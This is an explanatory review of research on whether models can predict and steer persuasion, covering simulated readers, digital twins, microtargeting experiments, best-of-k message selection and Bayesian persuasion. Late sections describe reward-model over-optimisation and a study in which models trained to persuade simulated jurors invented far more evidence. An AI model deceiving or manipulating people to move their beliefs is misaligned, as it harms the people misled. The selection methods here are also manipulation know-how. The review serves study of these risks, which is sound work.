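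Researchers also use simulated readers to compare how persuasive AI systems are, but the rankings depend heavily on the test. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published automated tests on the same fifteen models in the autumn of 2026. Some tests measured how far a simulated reader moved, while others had a model judge the text. Seven different models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. The average rank correlation between the eight tests with reliable scores was 0.25. Some of the disagreement arose because certain models refused the manipulative tasks and scored zero on them, but most of it remained when refusals were excluded. A high score from one simulated reader is therefore poor evidence of how another would respond, let alone a person.

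### Forecasts of randomised experiments

The average effect that an experiment measures should be easier to predict than one poster's decision, because individual quirks largely cancel out in the average.

The best-known favourable result fits that expectation. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) used an experiment in which 7,665 participants from 23 countries watched or read about a professional reacting to an incident at work, either angrily or without anger. Participants rated the professional on six characteristics, including warmth, competence and being out of control. Calculating the effect of anger on each characteristic separately for male and female professionals and for male and female participants gave 24 effects to forecast.

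The researchers asked 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same question 50 times each and averaged the valid answers. The correlation with the observed effects was 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. The averaged forecasts of 119 researchers reached 0.87. Averaging improved the GPT-4 and human forecasts substantially, since a single GPT-4 answer had a mean correlation of 0.75 and a single researcher's forecast 0.61.

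These numbers are impressive, but the 24 effects were less varied than they look. Gender made little difference, so most of the variation was between the six characteristics. A forecaster who knew roughly how anger affects each of the six could score highly while knowing nothing about the rest. Ordinary intuition seems to have been enough, because Lippert and colleagues also recruited two groups, mostly students, from a university subject pool, and their averaged forecasts reached 0.92 and 0.84 before they had any help.

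Choosing between persuasive messages is a different problem, because all the messages push the same opinion in the same direction. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people do this, using 172 real messages on 21 issues, such as legalising marijuana and cancelling student debt. Over 23,000 participants gave their opinions after reading either messages on three issues or no messages. Then 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 laypeople predicted the messages' effects.

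Practitioners and laypeople both did barely better than chance at predicting which messages would persuade. Practitioners looked somewhat better at first, but only because laypeople overestimated how persuadable the public was, and they had no meaningful advantage once the analysis allowed for that. Neither long experience nor expertise in the issue helped, even though 91% of the practitioners were directly involved in developing messages, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024).

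Expertise did help in *Politicizing mask-wearing* (2022), where 1,034 academics, behavioural practitioners and laypeople forecast how seven messages about masks would affect Democrats and Republicans. Forecasts correlated with results, and the academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople. Seven messages are too few to outweigh 172, but the result suggests that expertise sometimes helps.

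Neither study tested whether language models can forecast which arguments will persuade. Lippert and colleagues tested models on outcomes other than persuasion, and Broockman and colleagues tested only human forecasters. Together, the studies don't show whether a model that matched the experts in the first would be useless in the second, or whether newer models would now beat the practitioners. Finding out would require models to forecast the effects of a large set of messages that researchers had already tested in a persuasion experiment but whose results were not yet published.

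### Could the models have seen the answers?

A correct forecast is weaker evidence of a model's skill if the results were in its training data. Lippert and colleagues had strong grounds for ruling this out, because the findings of the anger experiment were unpublished when they queried the models, and the models' training data ended in September 2021. They also gave GPT-4 five of the six characteristics and asked it to add another, and it never produced the missing one. The researchers who wrote the prompt knew the results, which could have influenced the wording, so they committed to a single prompt.

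The debate and forum data are more likely to have appeared in the models' training data. The ChangeMyView discussions have been public for more than a decade. Rescala and colleagues prompted GPT-4 with 100 excerpts from debate.org, and it did not reproduce any debate in full, but they accept that this does not rule out memorisation. A model might retain which side won without being able to reproduce the debate.

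However, memorisation would normally raise scores, and these scores are low. If GPT-5.5 had memorised which replies earned deltas, it should have done much better than 59%. Memorisation is also unlikely to explain the 82% that Hoang and colleagues report, because the same model picked the winner only 57% of the time when asked directly. If answers did leak, some of these forecasts may be even weaker than they appear.

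### Effects that come out too large

Human forecasters tend to overestimate how much messages persuade people. Laypeople did in the study by Broockman and colleagues, and all three groups did with the messages about masks.

Language models also misjudge the size of effects, though they do not always overestimate it. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, turned each observation from a survey experiment on how accurate people find information into a prompt, and asked models to predict the person's rating from 0 to 10. The models reproduced the direction of several effects, but the size varied from model to model and did not consistently match the human data. Choi (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, simulated survey respondents judging misinformation. Simple statistical models explained much more of the variation in the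 simulated answers than in the human ones, largely because the simulated answers depended so heavily on the attitudes and habits listed in each profile. Real people with the same profile differ more, so a simulated audience may respond to an argument more uniformly than a real one would.

Errors in simulated readers' responses can also change which messages rank as most persuasive, which a uniform overestimate would not do. In one condition of the June 2026 simulations, the persuader offered no argument and only repeated that the proposition was true or false. Ordinary language models playing the reader shifted their stated beliefs more in response to this than to real arguments from GPT-5. In an extreme case, on whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, the simulated belief shifted by 89 points out of 100 after bare assertions and by less than half a point after GPT-5's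 arguments. When the researchers ranked bare assertion alongside five leading models, it came first or second of the six with the ordinary simulated readers and last with the reader that tracked related beliefs.

Researchers can still make use of forecasts that are wrong about size. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* proposes collecting predictions for everyone in a randomised experiment and real answers from only some of them. In its simplest form, the estimate is

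effect = *P*(all) + *Y*(some) − *P*(some),

where *P* is the predicted effect and *Y* the measured one. Suppose the model predicts an effect of 8 points across all participants. Among those who gave real answers, it predicts 9 points, but the measured effect is 3.5. The estimate is then 8 + 3.5 − 9 = 2.5 points. If the researchers choose at random whom to question, the model's exaggeration cancels on average. Accurate predictions make the estimate more precise, so fewer people have to answer. Bad ones add little or nothing, but they do not bias the result.

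### When all the messages work about equally well

A predictor cannot rank messages well if their effects hardly differ. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* (2023) gives an example from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants first rated many short messages for persuasiveness, and several scored significantly higher than a standard public health message. Researchers then tested four messages on separate groups. All four increased people's intentions to follow prevention guidelines compared with no message, but none consistently beat the standard one across three studies. One message that appealed to reciprocity seemed to work better at first, but the advantage was gone about two weeks later.

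A model that predicted the ratings would have looked successful in the first stage but been of no use in the second. This matters because language models do best at predicting ratings. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a model judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed with the human majority 72% of the time, whereas two human judges agreed with each other only 56% of the time. Dementaviciute and colleagues note the same divide in earlier work, where automated scores agree strongly with people on scoring arguments but have a mixed record on measuring changes in belief or behaviour.

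Small differences between messages are also hard to measure, which limits how well any forecaster can score. Suppose the true effects of a set of messages have a standard deviation of 1 point, and each measured effect has a standard error of 2 points. The measured effects then have a variance of 1² + 2² = 5, and only a fifth of that reflects real differences. Even if a forecaster knew every true effect, their predictions would have a correlation of only √(1/5), or 0.45, with the measured effects. They would pick the message with the larger measured effect from a random pair about 65% of the time.

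A standard error of 2 points is realistic. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30, achieving that standard error takes about 450 people per message and another 450 in the control group. Broockman and colleagues had roughly 390 observations per message, including the control group, though statistical adjustment can reduce the noise. Noisy measurements may therefore explain some of the practitioners' poor performance. But noise lowers everyone's score, and it doesn't explain why experienced practitioners did no better than laypeople.

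With enough data, differences between messages do appear. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 617 advertisements that campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 respondents. The advertisements' effects varied by a small but meaningful amount, and common theories of what makes an advertisement persuasive predicted that variation poorly. A good predictor could therefore find differences that experts' intuitions and the standard theories mostly miss. Joshua Kalla, a researcher on the study of practitioners, advises campaigns to test their messages in survey experiments, as some already do.

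## Does knowing the person make the forecast better?

Most of the predictors described so far had little information except text. Campaigns and social media companies often know people's age, party, religion and past opinions too. Whether this helps depends on what they want to predict.

### Three abilities

Personal data could help a model forecast what someone believes now, whether they will change their mind, or which message would persuade them more. Suppose a campaign for lower speed limits has two messages, a page of crash statistics and a story about one crash. A model forecasts how each message would change two people's support, which they rate from 0 to 100.

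| | View now | Change after statistics | Change after story | Model's forecast for either message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | +12 | +4 | +8 |
| Ben | 70 | +1 | +5 | +3 |

If the model is also given both starting views, it correctly predicts that Ana is easier to move than Ben, and its forecasts equal each person's average change. But it predicts that the two messages will work equally well, so the campaign can't use it to choose which one to send.

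The changes in the table break down into four parts:

change = overall average + openness of the person + strength of the message + match between the two

The two messages move Ana and Ben by 5.5 points on average. Ana moves 2.5 points more than average and Ben 2.5 points less, while the statistics move people 1 point more than average and the story 1 point less. The statistics suit Ana and the story suits Ben. A message that suits the person adds 3 points, and one that doesn't subtracts 3. Sending both people the statistics therefore moves them by 6.5 points on average, and sending each the message that suits them moves them by 8.5.

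Personal data improves the choice of message only if the match between person and message has a large enough effect to change which message works best. If the statistics had been more than 3 points stronger than average, they would have been the better message for Ben as well. The model in the table could still help a campaign that can afford to contact only one person, since it correctly identifies Ana.

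### What someone believes now

*What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a person's background or their earlier opinions better predict their other views. The study used the records of 5,775 users of debate.org, the source of the debates that Rescala and colleagues studied. Nine small language models, none trained for the task, predicted whether a user would agree with a statement. The score was the average of the F1 scores for "agree" and "disagree", in percent.

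With no information about the user, the models averaged 50.5, which is close to guessing. Demographic facts raised this to 56.0, earlier opinions to 56.5, and both together to 57.8. The best model reached 63.5. Demographics accounted for most of the improvement on politics and religion, while earlier opinions helped more on subjects like sports, cars and travel. In some categories, adding demographics to the opinions made the forecasts worse.

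Political opinions are much more strongly correlated with each other than these scores suggest. In *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, Durmus and Cardie (2019) trained a simple classifier on debate.org users' positions on a list of controversial issues. It told liberals from conservatives 92% of the time, compared with 58% for always guessing the larger group. The models that Malone and colleagues tested had no such training and had to predict views on topics ranging from the existence of God to whether bishops are worth more than knights in chess.

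A more ambitious approach is to build a "digital twin", a language model that receives a long record of one person's answers and then responds as that person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins of 1,784 Americans, each of whom had answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and background. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article. *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reported the results for Science News.

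| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. Random answers already score 0.629, so 0.748 is less impressive than it looks. Hundreds of extra answers barely improved accuracy over 14 demographic facts.

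The twins did improve the correlation across people. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that knows only their demographics might answer 3 for both, while the twins might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the twins' answers show which person feels less in control. That may be enough for someone who wants to find the most receptive readers. However, a correlation of 0.20 is weak, and it was lower on political questions.

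The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers the same model gave with no personal information than to the answers of the people they represented. The main tests used GPT-4.1, but switching to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not improve the results overall.

Errors about individuals often don't cancel out in a large group. In Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), digital twins built with Claude Opus 4.6 answered nearly 300 questions from recent surveys, and their results differed from those of real respondents by an average of 12 percentage points. The twins put approval of President Trump at 46%, compared with 34% in the survey, and only 3% of them said they had heard a lot about data centres, compared with 25% of real respondents. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public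 opinion*, adds that the twins exaggerated differences between demographic groups. A campaign that relied on them could therefore overestimate the case for sending different messages to different groups.

### Who will move

In *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Lukin, Anand and colleagues (2017) tested whether personality and prior belief help predict changes of view. Online workers who had taken a short test of five personality traits, including openness and agreeableness, rated their position on issues such as abortion and gun control before and after reading an argument. Some read a balanced summary by experts, and others a factual or an emotional exchange from a web forum. The study collected 5,185 responses.

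People who began at either extreme moved by 0.43 points on average, and everyone else moved by 0.51. The difference is small, and the study had no control group, so some of the movement may be ordinary variation in people's ratings. The balanced summaries moved both groups more than either kind of forum exchange did. Knowing that someone held an extreme view therefore helped a little to predict how far they would move, but it gave no reason to send them a different type of argument.

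Lukin and colleagues then trained a classifier to sort responses into large moves in one direction, large moves in the other, and little change. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Given the person's prior belief but not their personality, the classifier was right 57% of the time for summaries, 49% for factual exchanges and 53% for emotional ones. Adding all five personality traits raised these figures to 58%, 50% and 56%. F1 rose from 0.51 to 0.52 for summaries, from 0.46 to 0.49 for factual exchanges, and from 0.44 to 0.56 for emotional ones.

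Knowing people's personalities therefore improved the forecasts most for emotional arguments. Lukin and colleagues conclude that open, conscientious and agreeable people are more easily convinced by such arguments. The forecasts don't establish this, because the classifier would also have improved if agreeable people were *harder* to convince.

Durmus and Cardie predicted which debater each voter would give more points in political debates between a liberal and a conservative. Predictions based on which debater shared the voter's ideology were 80.4% accurate, compared with 59.6% for predictions based on features of the debate's language. Part of the gap arises because a model given only the debate must make the same prediction for every voter. Since voters disagree, no such model could have exceeded 75.4%.

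Votes often reflect loyalty more than persuasion, because most voters can award points to their own side without changing their view. Durmus and Cardie looked only at voters who had changed their stance in debates between an atheist and a Christian, and found that information about the voter and the language of the debate predicted the outcome equally well. Longpré, Durmus and Cardie (2019), in *Persuasion of the Undecided*, also tested only voters who had changed their stance, and found that language predicted better.

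| Study | Voters and debates | Always guessing the more common side | Language | Facts about the voter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durmus and Cardie | All voters, politics | 50.9% | 59.6% | 80.4% | 81.8% |
| Durmus and Cardie | Voters who changed stance, religion | 56.1% | 65.4% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| Longpré and colleagues | Undecided voters who took a side, all topics | 57.4% | 67.0% | 61.5% | 69.0% |
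| Longpré and colleagues | Voters who switched sides, all topics | 59.4% | 66.7% | 61.5% | 67.2% |

Longpré and colleagues suspect that language predicted better than facts about the voter in their study because they included every topic, and beliefs about politics and religion matter less in a debate about films. But Durmus and Cardie also ran their test for changed stances on all topics, and facts about the voter still predicted slightly better than language, at 63.0% to 61.0%. The choice of voters may matter more. Durmus and Cardie kept only voters who shared an ideology with one debater and not the other, which makes ideology as informative as it can be.

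Even the tests on voters who shifted measure only whether a model can predict which side benefited. A model could do well on them and still be unable to tell a persuadable voter from a stubborn one.

### Does personal data make a message more persuasive?

To find out whether anyone can use personal data to make messages more persuasive, researchers have to compare messages chosen or written with that data against messages chosen or written without it. The best-known evidence that this works comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). Its 900 participants each debated a question, such as whether students should wear uniforms, for about ten minutes against another person or GPT-4. The researchers assigned the sides at random. In some debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status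 and political affiliation.

Participants had 81% higher odds of ending up in closer agreement with their opponent when that opponent was GPT-4 with their personal data than when it was a human without the data. For GPT-4 without the data, the odds were 22% higher than for the same human baseline, a difference that could easily be chance. Human opponents did not benefit from having the data.

Comparing GPT-4 with and without personal data isolates the effect of that data. Salvi and colleagues originally reported a statistically significant difference (*P* = 0.04), but this was a calculation error. Their *Author Correction* (2026) gives a *P* value of 0.07 and a 49% gain in odds (95% confidence interval −3% to +128%), so personal data could plausibly provide a large benefit or none. The study's firm finding is that GPT-4 with personal data beat human debaters, but GPT-4's general debating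 skill could explain some of that advantage.

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) studied microtargeting, the use of detailed data about people to fit political messages to them, in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*. They focused on the choice between ready-made advertisements. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, more than 23,000 people watched one of many video advertisements about an immigration bill or a universal basic income, or saw only basic information. The researchers used their responses to train a model to predict which advertisement would work best for which people. They then showed each of over 5,000 new participants either the advertisement the model chose, the one that had done best overall, a random one, or only the basic information.

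Choosing each person's advertisement by a single characteristic, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best overall advertisement. Using more characteristics, up to four, gave no further benefit. The 70% is a relative gain, so if the best overall advertisement moved people by 3 points, the targeted ones would move them by about 5. The advantage differed considerably between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment.

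Other experiments found no clear benefit from tailoring messages. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write messages tailored to people's demographic and political characteristics. These moved opinion by 4.83 points, and messages written without that information moved it by 6.20, but chance could explain the difference. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored messages nor interactive ones were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

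*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports that, across four studies, political advertisements were consistently but slightly more persuasive when they matched the reader's personality. Its simulation suggests that matching would persuade about 2,500 more people out of every 100,000. The simulation counts people as persuaded if they rate the advertisement above the midpoint of a five-point persuasiveness scale, whether or not they change their view of the policy.

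### Why the results differ

Sample size explains some of the disagreement. Salvi and colleagues had 150 people debating each version of GPT-4. Their published margins of error imply that the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of personal data only if that effect was about 0.35 to 0.4 points on the five-point opinion scale. That is 9 or 10 points on a 100-point scale, about as large as the whole effect of talking to a language model in the 42,000-person experiment that Simon describes. A smaller but real gain would usually have gone undetected, and any statistically significant gain in a study this size is likely to be an overestimate.

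The result from Hackenburg and Margetts is more precise. Their *P* value of 0.226 implies that the true effect of tailoring was probably between a loss of 3.6 points and a gain of 0.8, so a large average benefit is unlikely for the kind of tailoring they tried. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they say they tested only one model and one way of prompting it, and that they expect other approaches to find an advantage.

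Tappin and colleagues' model learned which advertisements suit whom from thousands of measured responses to those same advertisements, whereas GPT-4 had to infer what would suit each person from a list of characteristics. If GPT-4 relies on stereotypes, as the digital twins did, its tailored messages may suit an imagined typical voter better than the actual person. In a debate, it can at least respond to what the person has just written. That could help explain why Salvi and colleagues saw a larger apparent gain than the studies of single messages did, though Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interaction.

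The topic may matter too, as the difference between Tappin and colleagues' two policies suggests. Salvi and colleagues found no significant advantage for GPT-4 with personal data over human debaters on topics where people held strong views. However, the estimated increase in odds was 64%, with a very wide margin of error, so their data do not show that personalisation stops working on such topics.

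How much it helps to know a person depends first on how much people's responses differ. If the same message works best for nearly everyone, even perfect knowledge of each person adds little. If responses do differ, a model still needs enough data to learn how. Four yes-or-no characteristics divide people into 16 groups. If the groups are equal in size and the model estimates each one separately, a standard error of 2 points for a message's average effect on everyone becomes 8 points for its effect on each group. Models can reduce this error by sharing information between groups, but small differences between groups would still be hard to find. This may be why Tappin and colleagues found that four characteristics worked no better than one, though a single characteristic may also have captured most of the useful differences already.

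## Why can a model that predicts persuasion also steer it?

A persuasion predictor produces a forecast, *f*(*m*, *x*), of how far message *m* will move person *x* towards some conclusion. A campaign can use it to steer that person by generating *k* candidate messages, scoring each one for them, and sending the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-*k* selection, requires no change to the predictor and no theory of why a message works.

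Steering also requires some things that the predictor doesn't supply. Somebody has to choose the goal, and the same forecasts can serve opposite goals. A campaign that wants people to keep their present view could show them the lowest-scoring arguments against it. There also have to be candidate arguments that differ in their effects, and a language model can write 20 versions of a reply in seconds. Finally, whoever is steering must control what the person sees. A researcher who forecasts deltas on ChangeMyView can't steer anybody, because the challengers decide what to post, but a chatbot's developer could run a selection step before every reply.

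### How much selection can gain

Suppose the candidates' true effects on a reader follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the predictor's scores, also normal, have a correlation of ρ with those effects. A message that scores *z* standard deviations above average then has an effect that is, on average, ρσ*z* points above average. The highest of *k* scores lies *e*ₖ standard deviations above the mean on average, where *e*ₖ is the expected maximum of *k* independent draws from a standard normal distribution. So, compared with sending a candidate at random,

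expected gain = ρ · σ · *e*ₖ.

The table assumes that σ is 2 points on the 0–100 opinion scale.

| Candidates (*k*) | *e*ₖ | Gain in points if ρ = 0.3 | Gain in points if ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| 12 | 1.63 | 0.98 | 1.96 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.12 | 2.24 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 3.01 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 3.89 |

Adding candidates brings quickly diminishing returns, because *e*ₖ grows only about as fast as the square root of 2 ln *k*. Going from 12 candidates to 1,000 roughly doubles the gain, and so does doubling the predictor's correlation while keeping 12 candidates.

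A predictor whose correlation with the true effects is 0.3 is weak. It picks the stronger of two random candidates about 60% of the time. Its skill can also be hard to detect. In the earlier example of noisy measurement, its correlation with the measured effects would be only 0.13. Someone who sends messages to millions of people could therefore still benefit from a predictor that looks nearly useless in a validation study.

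A spread of 2 points is high for professional advertising, though. Hewitt and colleagues estimated how much the true effects of campaign ads on vote choice varied in three sets of American races. The last two columns below apply the formula to their estimates, with 12 candidates. "Down-ballot" races are for offices below the presidency.

| Advertisements | Average effect (points) | Standard deviation | Gain if ρ = 0.3 | Gain with a perfect predictor |
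|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 down-ballot | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.73 | 2.44 |
| 2020 down-ballot | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| 2020 presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.49 |

These are effects on survey respondents immediately after viewing, and Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller ones in real campaigns. They still calculate that choosing an above-average advertisement over a below-average one could decide a close election. A campaign can also get scores without a model, by testing its advertisements on a sample of voters and using the results as forecasts. In Hewitt and colleagues' simulations, the best strategy was often to spend more than 10% of the media budget on such tests. The gain applies to every viewer, so campaigns that can afford to show the chosen advertisement most widely benefit most.

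Using a predictor to pick the best argument gains less when the candidates are similar. Suppose three-quarters of the variance in effects comes from an argument's content and a quarter from its wording. If a language model writes 12 versions with the same content, the spread among them is 1 point instead of 2. The gain also halves, to 0.49 points, assuming the predictor judges wording as well as it judges content.

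### When an accurate forecast is no help

The main objection to the argument is that a forecast can rest on things that accompany persuasion without causing it. Imagine 200 ChangeMyView posts with one reply each. Whatever the reply contains, the open-minded half of posters award a delta 40% of the time and the stubborn half 10%. Open-minded posters sound less hostile, so 80 of the 100 replies to them contain a concession, compared with 20 of the 100 to stubborn posters. Replies with a concession then win a delta 34% of the time, and replies without one 16% of the time.

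A predictor that learned this pattern would forecast well on new threads. But a challenger who used it to choose a reply would gain nothing, because no poster in the example responds to concessions. In the formula, ρ is the correlation across candidate messages for the same reader, which is zero here. It is also zero for the model that distinguished Ana from Ben but predicted that both messages would work equally well on each of them.

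Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, state the distinction formally. A model trained on ordinary records estimates E[*Y* | *m*], the average response among people who happened to read message *m*. Choosing a message requires E[*Y*(*m*)], the average response if everyone in the population were given it. In their example, people who use hate speech are more likely both to read it and to rate it highly, so the ratings are a misleading guide to how everyone else would respond.

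Confusing a forecast of what people will do with a forecast of how a message will affect them can lead to poor targeting. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analysed an experiment in which colleges in New York sent students reminders to renew their applications for financial aid. In 2017, the reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43%. They had more effect on students who already had a moderate or high chance of applying, which a model can forecast from past records. If a college could remind only some students, choosing those least likely to apply on their own would therefore work very poorly. The researchers' preferred rule put students with middling chances first, and achieved about 75% of the total benefit by reminding half of the students. Targeting the students most likely to apply also worked well. The forecasts were therefore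 useful, but only to someone who knew how they related to the effect of a reminder.

Better data can fix much of this problem. The matched pairs that Tan and colleagues built remove the effect of the poster's openness. Nabhani and colleagues' adjustment for individual posters and challengers is less dependable here. It uses random intercepts, which assume that each person's baseline chance of success is unrelated to what the replies contain, and that assumption is false in the example with concessions.

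Randomly assigning readers to messages removes every outside influence on who reads what. That is enough for a campaign to choose among messages it has already tested. Predicting the effect of new messages is harder, because the experiment measures the effect of each message as a whole, and a predictor has to estimate which features caused it. If the people who cited statistics also wrote more clearly, the predictor may attribute the effect of clear writing to the statistics. A language model that then adds statistics to an unclear reply will score higher without making the reply more persuasive.

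Lin and colleagues show how to use randomised data to estimate the response to a new language model's messages before sending any:

estimated response = average of [*P*(new model writes *m*) / *P*(experiment showed *m*)] × response to *m*.

If the new model writes a message three times as often as the experiment showed it, the method gives that message three times the weight. The method fails for messages that had no chance of appearing in the experiment. Lin and colleagues also combine this estimate with a predictor trained on ordinary, confounded records. They use the randomised data to cancel the predictor's bias, much as real answers can correct simulated ones in a survey experiment.

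The objection therefore limits what selection can achieve but doesn't rule it out. Selection produces some gain whenever predicted and actual persuasion are positively correlated across messages for the same reader. A campaign can test for this by sending the top-scoring message to a random half of its audience and a randomly chosen message to the other half. Researchers have tried versions of this test.

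### Selecting too hard

Under the formula, extra candidates always help, if only slightly, but this assumes that high scores are as trustworthy as ordinary ones. Real predictors tend to make their worst mistakes on unusual text, and searching through many candidates turns up more of it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it.

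*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a model can produce three outputs. Its reward model scores them with 60% of the weight on true quality and 40% on something irrelevant.

| Output | How often it appears | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score looks sensible in ordinary use, since it ranks A above B and C rarely appears. A random output has an average quality of 0.74. Choosing the highest-scoring of 4 outputs raises this to 0.84, mostly by replacing B with A. But with 20 candidates, C appears a third of the time and is chosen whenever it does, so average quality falls to 0.73, slightly worse than no selection. With 100 candidates, it falls to 0.47.

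The same rise and fall occurs with real models. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model answer school maths problems many times and used a reward model to choose among the answers. Accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then dropped to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On harder reasoning tasks, it dropped from 17.3% to 1.7%.

How soon optimising a flawed score starts to lower the true reward depends on which outputs the score misjudges. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two flawed scores in a model with five possible outputs. The largest error was the same size in both. One score overrated outputs that were initially rare, and as optimisation increased, the true reward rose from 0.31 to about 0.67 before falling to 0.40. The other overrated an output that was already common, and even a restricted search ended with a true reward of about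 0.04.

Persuasion predictors are known to make this kind of error. The ordinary simulated readers described earlier changed their views more in response to bare assertions than to GPT-5's arguments. Someone who used them to choose among many candidate messages might pick ones that only repeat the conclusion, which would probably do little to persuade real people.

But over-optimisation does not dependably protect against steering, because whoever selects the messages can correct for it. Yu and colleagues trained a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. A large error meant the answer was probably unusual, so they subtracted a multiple of the error from the answer's score. With this penalty, accuracy on the school maths problems was still 81.1% at 512 candidates. A campaign could apply the same penalty to unusual messages, or stop at 12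 candidates.

Training a model to persuade can also make its messages more persuasive but less truthful. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small language models to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. The reward was almost entirely the change in a juror's belief that the defendant was guilty. When the juror initially put the chance of guilt at 10%, training increased the average shift from 49 to 86 percentage points for one model and from 37 to 86 for another. The number of invented claims also rose, from about one per trial to more than six.

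The problem does not depend on an unusual juror, although the juror was a language model and people might be harder to fool with invented evidence. In 8,800 exchanges generated without this training, misrepresentation, invented evidence and logical appeals were all among the tactics most strongly associated with a change in belief. The reward did not distinguish between these tactics, so training could favour whichever was easiest to learn.

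### Steering with true statements

A rule against false statements would restrain those prosecutors, but not the one in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). This prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The judge wants to make the right decision, knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, and must report the result truthfully. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works and that the prosecutor designed it to get convictions.

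Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions for the guilty 30%. The prosecutor can do better with a test that flags every guilty defendant and also three in seven of the innocent. For 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Test result "guilty" | Test result "innocent" |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

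Half of the 60 defendants with a "guilty" result are guilty, which just meets the judge's standard. So the judge convicts all 60, including 30 innocent people, even though nobody has lied or hidden a result.

The prosecutor cannot achieve a conviction rate above 60%. A rational judge's belief in guilt can rise after one result and fall after another, but no investigation can move its average from the starting 30%. Here, the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The conviction rate therefore cannot exceed the prior divided by the threshold for conviction, which is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If the judge required 90% certainty, the maximum would be 0.3/0.9, or about 33%. The prosecutor gains only because the judge's decision flips at a threshold.

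The investigation doesn't make the judge's decisions more accurate. Acquitting everyone would have been right in 70 cases out of 100. Following the test results is also right in 70, with 30 guilty people convicted and 40 innocent people acquitted.

The prosecutor needs a good forecast of how the judge will respond. If the judge started from 25% instead of 30%, a "guilty" result from the same test would raise the judge's belief to only about 44%, which is too low to convict, and the conviction rate would fall from 60% to zero. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies prosecutors who don't know the judge's starting belief. A persuasion predictor could supply some of that missing information.

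Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion in this literature as influencing behaviour by providing information, and assumes that listeners understand where the information came from and respond rationally. A sender can therefore steer listeners without deceiving them or exploiting a bias. The prosecutor's commitment to report every result is a strong assumption, though Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and that medical journals require researchers to register trials in advance. They also prove that a sender facing a rational listener can't gain more in any other communication game, including ones where the sender may withhold facts or lie. Real readers could be easier to steer, because they may not take into account that somebody chose what they are reading.

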